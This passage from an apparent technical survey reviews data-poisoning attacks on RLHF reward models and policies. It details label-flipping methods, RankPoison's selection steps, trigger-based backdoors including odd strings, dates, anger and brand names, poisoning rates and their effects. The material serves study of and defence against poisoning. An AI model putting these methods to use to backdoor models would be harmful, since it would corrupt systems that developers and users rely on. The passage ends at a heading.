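The supplement example has one relevant weight, with a curvature of 3.2, and each flip shifts the gradient by 1. The formula predicts that the first flip will raise the weight by 1/3.2, or 0.31. The true rise, from ln(4/16) to ln(5/15), is 0.29. For seven flips, the formula predicts a rise of 2.19, but the true rise is only 1.59 because the loss curves more sharply as the labels approach an even split. Because the formula divides by the curvature, an attacker who uses it tends to choose features that few comparisons test.

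Labels can take only whole values, but the attacker treats them as fractions during the calculation, then flips the ones with the largest estimated effects, up to the budget. The attacker also doesn't know the random starting point of the developer's training, so the algorithm averages its estimates over several randomly initialised networks. The formula strictly holds only once training has finished, so this version is better understood as a rule of thumb than as an exact calculation. It worked, though, while a variant that started from a trained network had almost no success in the robot experiments. Wu and colleagues think that variant was too sensitive to the starting point.

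The main computational burden is the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. A standard method for avoiding the full matrix took about 12 hours for a single attack on the Atari data and about 5 hours on the product data, and it still scaled poorly. It worked better, and took less computation, to compress each outcome to 20 numbers or fewer with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and to plan the attack on a small stand-in network. The attacker then doesn't need to know the real architecture.

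The greedy search by Yang and colleagues avoids the Hessian in a different way. Their attacker chooses the final weights in advance, so unlike an attacker who specifies only an outcome, it doesn't have to predict where training will end up. They prove that the search finds the right flips when the shifts point in different enough directions. In a synthetic test, this guarantee covered only three flips, but the search still found most of the correct flips when there were well over three.

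### Ranking by resemblance

The rank-by-distance attack computes one distance per comparison and sorts the comparisons by it. To promote a target, the attacker measures the distance between the target and the losing outcome in each comparison, then flips the labels where that distance is smallest. Each flipped label then marks an outcome similar to the target as the winner. To demote a target, the attacker measures the distance to the winning outcomes instead. If there are several targets, the attacker uses the distance to the closest one.

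Wu and colleagues tried three ways to measure the distance between outcomes. The simplest compares the outcomes' raw features and needs no model. The second compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers a reward model uses to represent them internally. The third compares the scores the model gives them, so it treats two outcomes with similar scores as similar even if they have nothing else in common. The second and third both require a reward model trained on clean data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, from 2025, describes a cruder method that doesn't use distances. It finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses all or some of them.

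Ranking by distance ignores the other outcome in the comparison. If both outcomes closely resemble the target, their features barely differ and flipping the label has almost no effect, yet the flip still goes to the top of the ranking. The gradient attack accounts for this and for the curvature, but its accuracy depends on its estimates. With images or text, those estimates come from heavily compressed data and a different network from the one under attack. The simple ranking can use the full representation of each outcome, which probably explains much of its success in high dimensions.

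### Results in four domains

To test the attacks on the hardest cases, Wu and colleagues tried to promote the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest and to demote the one it scored highest. The success rate for promotion is the chance that the outcome being promoted scores at least as high as another outcome. The researchers collected new data for each of five runs, except in the language-model experiment, which they ran only once because of its cost.

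| Domain | Training comparisons | Promotion success | Flips | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | about 30,000 | 100% at 0.3% | about 90 | only rank-by-distance was practical |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 1,250 | over 60% at 5%, about 90% at 10% | about 63 and 125 | gradient |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 1,250 each | just over 50% at 10% | 125 | gradient |
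| Atari games | not given | nearly 50% at 5% | not known | about equal |
| Product recommendation | 4,500 | 60–70% at 1%, 100% at 5% | 45 and 225 | rank-by-distance |

The language-model experiment used LLaMA-7B as the reward model, with labels marking which of two responses was less harmful. The robot data were 30-step sequences of random movements, labelled according to the simulator's own reward. The product-recommendation experiment used comparisons between customers' comments, built from Amazon ratings of home and kitchen goods.

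Even for the robots, where the gradient attack was best overall, the two attacks performed about equally with budgets of up to 5%. Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion there. In Hopper, ranking by distance demoted the target almost completely by flipping 1% of the labels (12 or 13). Results for five targets at once were similar to those for one.

The best distance measure varied without an obvious pattern. Comparing raw pixels worked worst of the three in the Atari game Breakout and best in Qbert. For products, comparing the text embeddings of the comments clearly beat comparing their scores. An attacker who doesn't know which measure to use would have to try several on a copy of the data.

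The numbers of flipped labels differ much less between the reward models than the poisoning rates do. By rate, the language model looks at least ten times as vulnerable as the other reward models, but much of that difference comes from the size of the safety dataset. The counts don't measure vulnerability either, because the models and outcomes differ.

### Hiding the attack and working from part of the data

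Clean accuracy changed little in any domain, although neither attack is designed to preserve it. On the product data, the neural reward model fitted all of its training labels before the attack and ordered 92.3% of the test comparisons correctly. A network that flexible can fit a few hundred false labels while still fitting nearly all the honest ones, which may explain why accuracy changed so little. The test set had only 500 comparisons, so a developer could easily miss a small drop.

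Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who could see and change only part of the dataset. On the robot and Atari data, the attack's success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank, so comparisons less similar to the target seem to have been adequate substitutes. They didn't repeat this test on the safety data, where it would matter most.

Annotators normally label only the comparisons that the developer assigns them. The larger version of the safety dataset has about 330,000 pairs from only 70 annotators, and Wu and colleagues point out that four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it, 20 times the rate their attack needed. But if the developer assigns comparisons at random, those four would label only about 6% of the comparisons that involve the target, which is rarely enough to outweigh the other labels. To attack one target successfully, an attacker would need access to the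 stored labels, control over who labels what, or far more annotators.

The attacker can't see future outcomes, so it chooses which labels to flip using the outcomes already in the data. Wu and colleagues prove that this works with enough samples, but their bound is very loose. For a reward model with 20 features, it requires about 1.3 million sampled outcomes to come within 0.1 of the best possible success rate with 95% confidence. The experiments succeeded with a few thousand, so the theorem justifies the approach but doesn't explain how well it worked.

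### Why the safety data were so easy to poison

Wu and colleagues attribute the language-model result mainly to repetition. The safety dataset draws on a fairly small set of prompts and responses, so the same response appears in many comparisons. An attacker looking for losing responses near the target finds exact copies of it, and each flipped copy directly changes the evidence about the target's score. Without copies, the attacker has to flip comparisons of similar responses and rely on the model to generalise from them to the target.

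Repetition can also protect a target. If 1,000 honest comparisons involved the target, 90 flips could not outvote them unless people were already closely divided. The safety data were easy to poison because there were enough copies for an attacker to find, but still few enough to outvote. Wu and colleagues did not report repeating the attack with duplicates removed, which would have tested this explanation. They also had only one run, so the result could partly reflect the particular targets.

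Other collection methods produce different amounts of repetition. For InstructGPT, each response in a ranking of four to nine appeared in three to eight comparisons, all from the same ranking. One annotator could reverse all the direct evidence about a response by moving it from the bottom of a ranking to the top. But similar responses to other prompts would still affect its score, and the reward model might not reproduce the change. The robot data had hardly any exact repeats because the movements were random. The attacks still worked there, though less completely, so the vulnerability is not limited to the safety data, even though the 0.3% figure is specific to it.

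### Making answers longer without making them less safe

Some attackers want to change a general habit rather than the score of one outcome. RankPoison, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RLHFPoison*, makes a language model give longer answers. Customers often pay by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, so longer answers cost them more. The attack chooses its flips in three steps:

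1. Find the comparisons in which the shorter response won.
2. Among these, keep the ones to which a clean reward model gives the most similar scores, up to a quarter of the dataset.
3. Flip the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

Steps 2 and 3 select pairs that differ little in safety and a lot in length, so the flips mainly change how the learned reward treats length. Flipped labels also look least suspicious on these pairs, because annotators could plausibly disagree about which response is safer.

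Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the larger safety dataset and examined the attack's effect on the model's answers. If they used all 330,000 pairs, flipping 5% of the labels meant flipping about 16,500.

| | Honest labels | Random choice after step 1 | RankPoison | RankPoison without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 | 116 |
| Answers longer than the honest model's | – | 57% | 73% | 82% |
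| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer, compared with 17% for random flips, and caused less harm. But the random flips also came only from comparisons in which the shorter response had won, so the difference between the two methods reflects only what steps 2 and 3 add. Random flips drawn from the whole dataset would probably have affected length much less. At a poisoning rate of 1%, RankPoison had no advantage over random flips.

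The random flips also show that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how the model trained on it behaves. Safety accuracy was almost unchanged, at 69.86% with the flips and 69.92% without them, but the share of harmful answers nearly doubled.

The attacker doesn't need a clean reward model for step 2. When Wang and colleagues used a publicly available moderation model instead, answers averaged 91 tokens and 8.3% were harmful. The method can also target features other than length. With flips that favoured exclamation marks, 76% of the trained model's answers contained one, up from 1.7%. RankPoison assumes access to the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

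### Random flips compared with chosen ones

Reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) flipped labels at random in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average score gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for a reward model based on DeBERTa, and when 32.6% were flipped for one based on the larger Gemma-2-2B. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and 0.804 when a quarter of its training labels were randomised.

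Policies trained on the learned rewards can be similarly tolerant of flipped labels. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B trained with an ordinary reward model beat its starting version in 80.0% of cases with the original labels and 78.3% with a fifth of them flipped. Flipping two fifths lowered this to 69.7%.

Flips that all push the learned reward in the same direction do more damage than the same number of random flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on the responses' length, using DPO on Pythia-2.8B. Accuracy was 63.3% with clean labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random reduced it to 62.3%, while flipping 10% according to length reduced it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. The drop is so large because length varies in nearly every comparison. An attacker who wanted to stay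 hidden would avoid choosing flips by length.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried to make models generally more harmful. They trained a policy with DPO on honest labels, used it to compute the gap between the implied scores of the two answers in each of 42,537 comparisons, and flipped the labels with the largest gaps. Flipping 25% of the labels this way did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random, a rate at which the labels carry no information. When they also added a trigger to the prompts, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) selected this way had roughly the same effect as poisoning 4–5% at random, judging by GPT-4's ratings of the answers. A more elaborate selection method based on gradients worked better than random choice but no better than the score gap.

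This rule is nearly the opposite of step 2 in RankPoison, which keeps the smallest gaps, because the two attacks have different goals. Flipping the clearest judgments about harm can work well for destroying a model's safety training, but it is a bad way to lengthen the model's answers unnoticed. A defender therefore can't assume that poisoned labels will be either the most surprising ones or the least surprising.

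Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the selected comparisons differ between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, while the top 0.5% for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. They take this as a sign that the choice is specific to each model. But an attack planned on one model might still work on another despite low overlap, because different sets of flips can produce the same reward. In the robot experiments, attacks planned on a stand-in network worked almost as well as attacks that used the real architecture.

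Most of the evidence about chosen flips comes from older models. Wu and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, as did Wang and colleagues in a paper presented at a conference in August 2024. In 2025, Kusaka and colleagues reran RankPoison through DPO on the somewhat newer Phi-3.5-mini, and it still lengthened the model's answers. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested attacks on log-linear policies, flipping 30% of 160,000 comparisons, a rate they describe as a stress test. Nobody appears to have repeated the promotion and demotion attacks on a language-model reward model from 2025 or 2026. The newer models' tolerance of random flips is weak evidence that they would withstand chosen ones.

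## Errors that appear only when a trigger is present

Promotion and demotion attacks must outweigh the honest comparisons about the same outcome. An attacker can avoid most of that competition by tying the error to a trigger that rarely appears in honest comparisons.

### What counts as a backdoor

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, define a backdoored reward model by two inequalities. Let $y_+$ be the response to a prompt $p$ that honest people prefer, $y_-$ the other response, and $p+t$ the same prompt with the trigger added. Then

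$$r(p,\,y_+) > r(p,\,y_-)$$

$$r(p+t,\,y_+) < r(p+t,\,y_-)$$

The first inequality keeps the backdoor hidden, and the second describes the error it causes. The definition also needs a condition from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), that the change to the input must not change which response people prefer. Otherwise it would count some correct reversals as errors. If a user adds a request for a one-sentence answer, for example, a good reward model should switch from preferring a long answer to preferring a short one. The paper treats backdoors as the extreme case of a wider fault, in which even harmless rewording can reverse a reward model's ordering. A reversal therefore doesn't prove poisoning. Scores alone can't show that a reversal is an error either, because someone has to judge whether the added feature should have changed the ordering.

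No real reward model satisfies either inequality for every pair, so researchers measure accuracy twice on the same test comparisons, once unchanged and once with the trigger added to every prompt. Random scores would give 50% accuracy. A model that is normally 74% accurate would fall to 26% if the trigger reversed every ordering, so an attacker can't expect to push accuracy much lower than that.

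### Why a rare trigger is cheap to teach

Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so a fixed bonus for a trigger in the prompt would raise both scores equally and cancel out. The reward model has to learn how the trigger changes the value of something in the responses. In the simplest case, $h$ is the difference in harmlessness between the two responses, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the score gap is

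$$(w + v\,t)\,h$$

Honest comparisons have $t=0$, so they determine $w$ but provide no evidence about $v$. The poisoned comparisons all push $v$ in the same direction, and only the penalty on large weights limits it, as in the supplement example when no honest comparison covers the feature. If $w$ is 1, the ordering reverses once $v$ falls below −1, and $v=-2$ gives an exact mirror image. On a clean test, $v$ drops out of the formula, so clean accuracy stays the same however large the planted error becomes.

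A neural network doesn't separate $w$ from $v$ this neatly, so some of the damage could spread to prompts without the trigger. The advantage also shrinks if the trigger is common, because honestly labelled comparisons that contain it push $v$ back towards zero.

Researchers have tried several types of trigger: odd strings that nobody would type by accident, ordinary phrases, dates, topics, tones of voice, and features of the response instead of the prompt. The type largely determines who sets off the backdoor. An odd string suits an attacker who plans to use the finished model and make it drop its safeguards on demand. An everyday trigger affects other people, who set off the backdoor without knowing it.

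### Reversing a reward model with 212 comparisons

The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's study is an annotator who writes prompts and judges the responses, which is more access than flipping labels requires. To simulate this attacker, Rando and Tramèr added a command-like word to the end of some prompts in HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons and reversed the labels on those pairs. They trained reward models based on LLaMA-2 and tested them on about 2,200 comparisons.

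| Poisoned comparisons | Rate | 7B accuracy, without and with trigger | 13B accuracy, without and with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.1% and 73.3% | 76.6% and 76.3% |
| 212 | 0.5% | 74.5% and 42.5% | 75.0% and 45.1% |
| about 425 | 1% | 74.6% and 42.3% | 75.8% and 42.0% |
| about 1,280 | 3% | 74.1% and 38.2% | 76.4% and 29.5% |
| about 1,700 | 4% | 74.0% and 30.4% | 76.0% and 31.4% |
| about 2,130 | 5% | 74.4% and 28.2% | 77.0% and 28.7% |
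| 4,253 | 10% | 74.1% and 27.2% | 75.2% and 28.4% |

(The paper once prints the rate for 212 comparisons as 0.05%. Since 4,253 comparisons are 10% of the data, 0.5% is correct.)

With 212 poisoned comparisons, accuracy on triggered prompts fell below chance, about 60–65% of the way to a complete reversal. At 5% poisoning the reversal was nearly complete, so doubling the poison again had little further effect. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points, and all the poisoned 7B models scored slightly higher than the clean one.

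The sizes of the score gaps suggest that the reward models learned a general rule. As the poisoning rate rose, the test pairs that the models ranked correctly by the widest margins without the trigger tended to be the ones they ranked incorrectly by the widest margins with it. Memorising individual poisoned training pairs wouldn't produce that pattern.

The 13B model was no harder to poison than the 7B model, though this is a narrow range of sizes. Choosing which comparisons to poison didn't consistently help the attack. Rando and Tramèr tried selecting the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, as scored by a clean reward model, and selecting pairs on a single topic such as murder. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, random selection lowered accuracy the most, to 42.5%, compared with 49.1% for the pairs with the largest harmfulness gap and 54.4% for the single topic. At 3%, random selection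 lowered it the least, to 38.2%, compared with about 30% for the other two. At 5%, accuracy was 28–29% for all three.

Choosing which pairs to flip matters much more when there is no trigger. With a rare trigger, any pair whose responses differ in harmfulness teaches the same association. Selection's smaller effect with a trigger is harder to reconcile with the triggered DPO attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues, which worked much better when pairs were selected by score gap. The difference may partly be because accuracy measures only whether the ordering reversed, whereas they measured how harmful the answers were.

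Six other odd strings, one of them a single character, worked about as well as the first trigger. But a backdoored reward model doesn't always produce a backdoored policy. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had no meaningful effect on the final policy unless the attacker also poisoned an earlier training stage.

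### A brand name as the trigger

An attacker can also put the trigger in the responses instead of the prompts. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a reward model favour answers that mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone. They had a language model rewrite good answers to include the name. They then injected comparisons that ranked these rewritten answers above answers people had rejected, and ranked answers that mentioned the name in the opposite tone below both.

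They tested six names in positive and negative tones on two public datasets, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives averages over names and tones.

| | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Honest comparisons | 44,000 | 349,000 |
| Injected comparisons | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1%) |
| Clean accuracy, before and after | 71.8% and 71.8% | 72.6% and 72.7% |
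| Rewritten answer outscores the one people preferred, before and after | 22.2% and 87.8% | 64.7% and 89.8% |
| Wanted tone outscores opposite tone, before and after | 49.7% and 91.9% | 49.3% and 91.7% |

The fourth row matters most to the attacker, because a rewritten answer has to beat good answers as well as bad ones. The poisoned data contained no comparisons with good answers, so the reward model generalised from the injected pairs. The result on Stanford Human Preferences is weaker evidence of the poison's effect, because the clean reward model already scored the rewritten answers higher 65% of the time. That dataset comes from Reddit, and the reward model may have given higher scores to a language model's polished prose. On HH-RLHF, the clean model scored the rewritten answers lower in most cases, so the poison clearly caused the change. The rewritten answers there outscored the preferred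 ones 95% of the time with a positive tone and 80% with a negative one, so praise was easier to plant than criticism.

### Poisoning rate, model size and choice of trigger

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It trained the models with DPO, so its results describe what the models wrote, not the scores of a separate reward model. One attack poisoned 3% of the comparisons to make models mention a brand or a political subject when a trigger, an ordinary question, appeared at the end of the prompt. The other attack poisoned 5% to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the same trigger appeared.

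Averaged over four names, the trigger increased how often the name was mentioned by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, the frequency usually stayed within 2 points of a clean model's.

Model size had no consistent effect on the naming attack. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The larger Yi and Gemma models resisted slightly better than the smaller ones. The pattern was more consistent for the attack on answer quality. In each of the six families that Fu and colleagues tested at more than one size under the same version number, the largest model lost more quality on average than the smallest. This may be because larger models had more quality to lose, since the loss was measured as the drop from a clean model's score.

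Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often the name appeared. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, the fit was

$$\ln f = 143\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $r$ the rate, both as fractions. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial effect, but its own equation implies the opposite at low rates. Going from no poison to 0.1% would raise the frequency from 0.06% to 0.07%. The relation can't continue indefinitely at high rates either. For the same model and the name Trump, the fitted line passes 100% at a rate of about 2.7%.

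The choice of trigger mattered far more here than it did for Rando and Tramèr, whose strings were all unusual. A command-like word raised mentions of Tesla by 97 points in Llama-3-8B and 99 in Qwen-1.5-14B, and two phrases that made no sense in context had nearly as large an effect. A common polite word raised them by only 7 and 3 points. Honest comparisons containing the common word may have counteracted the poison, but Fu and colleagues didn't measure how often each trigger occurred in the clean data. They emphasise how poorly the successful triggers fitted the surrounding text.

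A backdoor can also respond to triggers that the attacker never used in training. Fu and colleagues added a line stating the year to every prompt, with 2022 or 2023 on the honest comparisons and 2024 or 2025 on the poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the honest years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For years that did not appear in training, the score was 63 for 2020 and 2021, 28 for 2026, and 32 for 2027. Version numbers produced a similar but weaker effect. An attacker could therefore plant an error that begins after a certain date, and a developer who tested only with earlier dates would miss it. Fu and colleagues go too far in calling this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is in training. The models learned from the labels to treat later years differently, and the experiment gives no evidence that they were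 concealing a goal.

In a test on Llama-2-7B, a variant of DPO built for noisy labels offered little protection, reducing the average loss of quality from 30.0 to 28.6 points. A variant designed to reduce overfitting lowered it to 22.7.

A model can learn the planted ordering well without consistently showing it in what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the PoisonBench method, poisoning 10% of the comparisons and using questions about AI as the trigger. Both models tested came to favour the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. But on new prompts, one model produced the planted behaviour only 30% of the time and the other only 7%.

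### Angry users and disguised images

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed trigger with an angry tone. They wanted a model to give harmful answers when a request for help with violence expressed anger, whatever the wording. They generated more than 5,000 angry sentences, chose a varied but representative set, added these to violent prompts, and reversed the preference labels. Most of the experiments used DPO.

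With 1% of the comparisons poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of prompts with angry sentences that weren't in the training data, and with 10% poisoned, to 86%. Choosing the same number of angry sentences at random gave 62% and 63%, so careful selection mattered more with 10% poisoned. A similar attack based on fear also worked. Each sentence appeared in only two to four poisoned comparisons, so a reviewer has no single suspicious string to search for.

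These percentages overstate the effect of the planted association with anger. At the 1% rate, a model poisoned with a fixed odd word as the trigger instead of anger still gave harmful answers to 48% of the angry prompts. The anger-based poison raised that share by about 24 points.

*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no false labels. The attack targets a reward model for image generators, trained on pairs of images with a prompt. The attacker submits images, and honest annotators label them. One image in each poisoned pair looks ordinary, but the attacker has altered it slightly so that the reward model's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, represents it as containing something else. The other image is lower quality, so annotators tend to reject it. Their label is correct for the images they saw, but the reward model learns to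 favour the hidden content.

In one test, the trigger was the word "old" and the hidden content was a pair of glasses. Duan and colleagues poisoned about 390 (3%) of the 13,000 pairs in a dataset. A clean image generator drew glasses in 11% of its pictures of old people. Training on undisguised poisoned images raised this to 92–100%, and training on disguised ones raised it to 73–83%. Replacing the triggers with synonyms lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 22 percentage points, so the error wasn't confined to the exact words.

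The disguise needs stronger evidence because Duan and colleagues assessed it with numerical measures of image similarity, which can't show whether annotators would notice anything odd or choose the image the attacker wants. The attacker is supposed not to know the reward model, but the attacker and the reward model both used CLIP, a widely available image encoder. A developer with a different encoder might be harder to fool. Even so, the attack shows a limit of checking labels, since a second honest annotator would probably confirm the poisoned label.

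### Does the count or the share matter?

Rando and Tramèr poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of their data. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, 212 would also be enough to backdoor a reward model trained on a million comparisons, where they would make up about 0.02% of the data. If it depends on their share of the data, the attacker would need 5,000.

Most of the experiments on preference data can't distinguish these possibilities because they vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the count and the share rise together. Rando and Tramèr infer that the share matters more, because training the policy for two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. But a second pass repeats the same poisoned and clean prompts, so it doesn't show what would happen if the clean data grew while the poison stayed fixed.

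The two datasets in Best-of-Venom come closer to such a test. Stanford Human Preferences is about eight times the size of the HH-RLHF subset, yet 1.75 times as many injected comparisons produced a similar preference for the wanted tone. Matching the 4.6% rate would have taken about 16,000 injected comparisons. This is weak evidence that the number of poisoned comparisons matters more than their share of the data, because the datasets differ in content and Baumgärtner and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest attack that works.

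The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as models grow comes from other kinds of training data. Souly and colleagues found in October 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

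They found much the same in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German when it saw a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Nearly all the other examples were questions without the trigger, answered in English. Having a hundred times as many of these ordinary examples therefore did little to counteract the backdoor, as the formula with $w$ and $v$ predicts.

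Souly and colleagues didn't test preference data, and their counts may not carry over to it. A supervised example contains the whole answer the attacker wants, while a comparison only records which of two responses is better. The counts also depend on the training setup. With 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. And the planted behaviours were simple. The study makes it unsafe to assume that a larger preference dataset protects against backdoors, but it doesn't establish that 250 comparisons, or any other fixed number, would be enough to plant one.

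Whether the number of poisoned comparisons needed stays constant as honest data grows probably depends on the trigger, just as the number of flips in the supplement example depends on what the added data cover. A constant number is plausible for an odd string, but less so for anger, the word "old" or the name of a well-known company, which all occur in honest data. To test this, one could hold the poisoned comparisons fixed and vary only the amount of honest data, once with an odd string and once with an everyday trigger.

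## Whether the error survives training of the final model

A planted error in a reward model affects users only if policy training turns it into behaviour, because users see the policy's answers and not the reward model's scores. This requires the policy to produce the target outcome at least occasionally during training, the reward model to score it well above the alternatives, and the gain in reward to exceed the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

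### From a wrong score to a changed answer

Suppose the policy starts out giving the attacker's answer with probability $p$, and the poisoned reward model scores that answer $\Delta$ higher than anything else the policy writes. Under the drift penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of the answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so its new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

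An answer that starts with probability $p$ reaches a probability of one half when its score advantage is $\Delta = \beta\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. With β = 0.1, an answer that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs an advantage of 0.69, and one that starts at 1 in a million needs 1.38. Doubling β doubles both figures. In principle, even a very rare answer can become the most likely one, because the advantage it needs grows only logarithmically as $p$ shrinks.

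In practice, the reward model can't reward an answer that the policy never writes during training, however large the planted error. If a trigger appears in 212 prompts and the policy writes one response to each, there is an 81% chance that a 1-in-1,000 answer never turns up. With 2,130 triggered prompts, that chance falls to 12%. The average push on the answer's log-odds is also weaker when the answer is rare. Leaving the penalty aside, it is proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is about 250 times smaller when $p$ is 1 in 1,000 than when $p$ is one half.

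An attacker who controls the prompts can make the answer more common. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) consider an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on a chatbot's responses. The user asks the model to flip a coin and state a truth on heads and a falsehood on tails, then upvotes the falsehood. The researchers aim for an even split because the model must produce the falsehood often enough to collect votes, but if it always did, there would be nothing left to reinforce. The expression $p(1-p)$ also peaks at one half.

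To find the upper limit of such an attack, researchers put the false statements and votes directly into the training data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones.

### A corrupted reward model and an unchanged policy

Rando and Tramèr needed 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%) to push their reward model's accuracy below chance on prompts with the trigger. They then trained policies against the poisoned reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To test each policy, they gave it 224 prompts with and without the trigger and had a clean reward model score how harmful the answers were. They removed the trigger before scoring so only the answers could affect the result.

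The backdoor appeared in the policy at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,130 comparisons, and became stronger at 10%. Lower rates did not produce it under the standard settings. The threshold was the same for policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Raising the poisoning rate in these experiments increased the reward model's error. Its accuracy on triggered pairs fell from 42.5% at a rate of 0.5%, where it still often favoured the safe answer, to 28.2% at 5%. A higher rate also exposed the policy to the trigger more often, because Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts to train the policy.

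The exceptions to the 5% threshold help separate the effect of the reward model's error from the effect of the policy's exposure to triggered prompts. At a 3% rate, one pass of policy training over the prompts failed to install the backdoor, but two passes succeeded. The reward model was the same, so the extra exposure must have made the difference. Yet the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though triggered prompts came up more often in training (about 2,550 times against 2,130). This is probably because the reward model's error was smaller at 3%.

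The attack also worked at 3% when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, though it spread little to other topics. The reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 30.2%. Random poisoning at 4% produced almost the same accuracy, 30.4%, but the attack failed. A reward model's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict what the policy will do. Concentrating the poison on one topic probably helped by giving the policy repeated practice at one kind of harmful answer.

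Reusing prompts matters most when the trigger is an odd string. If a developer trained the policy on fresh prompts, such a string would almost certainly never appear, and the policy would have no chance to learn the string's effect. An everyday phrase or topic would still appear. Rando and Tramèr defend their assumption that developers reuse prompts by pointing out that Anthropic did so when it built the dataset they attacked.

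When policy training did transmit the error, it also made the error apply more broadly. PPO produced a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics, while fine-tuning a model on the same poisoned data without reinforcement learning did not, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

The average harmlessness score on clean prompts stayed the same as the poisoning rate rose, which Rando and Tramèr take as a sign that the attack is hard to detect. But in several of the sample answers they print, both policies trained with 10% poison reply to a clean prompt with only an ellipsis. These replies are harmless, so the score doesn't reveal the fault, but a developer would notice that they are useless. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced degenerate text.

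### Promoting one answer is easier than changing a rule

Wu and colleagues produced an error that survived policy training by flipping far fewer labels. They picked a response at random as the target, flipped labels to promote it, and trained a policy against the resulting reward model. Without the attack, the policy chose the target less than 1% of the time. It chose the target 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped (about 300), 93.5% with 3% flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped. This was again a single run, with one target.

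The promotion attack has one fixed target response and no trigger, so training strengthens the same words each time the policy writes the target. In the backdoor attack, the policy has to learn both a new behaviour and the condition for it, because it must comply with any harmful request when the trigger is present and refuse otherwise. Complying means writing a different answer to each request, and on most of the training prompts the policy is rewarded for refusing very similar requests.

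The errors in the reward models also differed in strength. Flipping 0.3% of the labels had already made a target outscore every other response, so at 1% the policy was probably training against a nearly complete error. The reward model with 212 poisoned comparisons had a partial error. The studies also used different data and chose their labels differently, so the goal may not explain the whole gap.

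The RankPoison attack made answers longer by flipping 5% of the labels, which is consistent with this explanation. A policy always writes some answers longer than others, so training can start to favour the longer ones immediately.

### Picking the best of 32 answers

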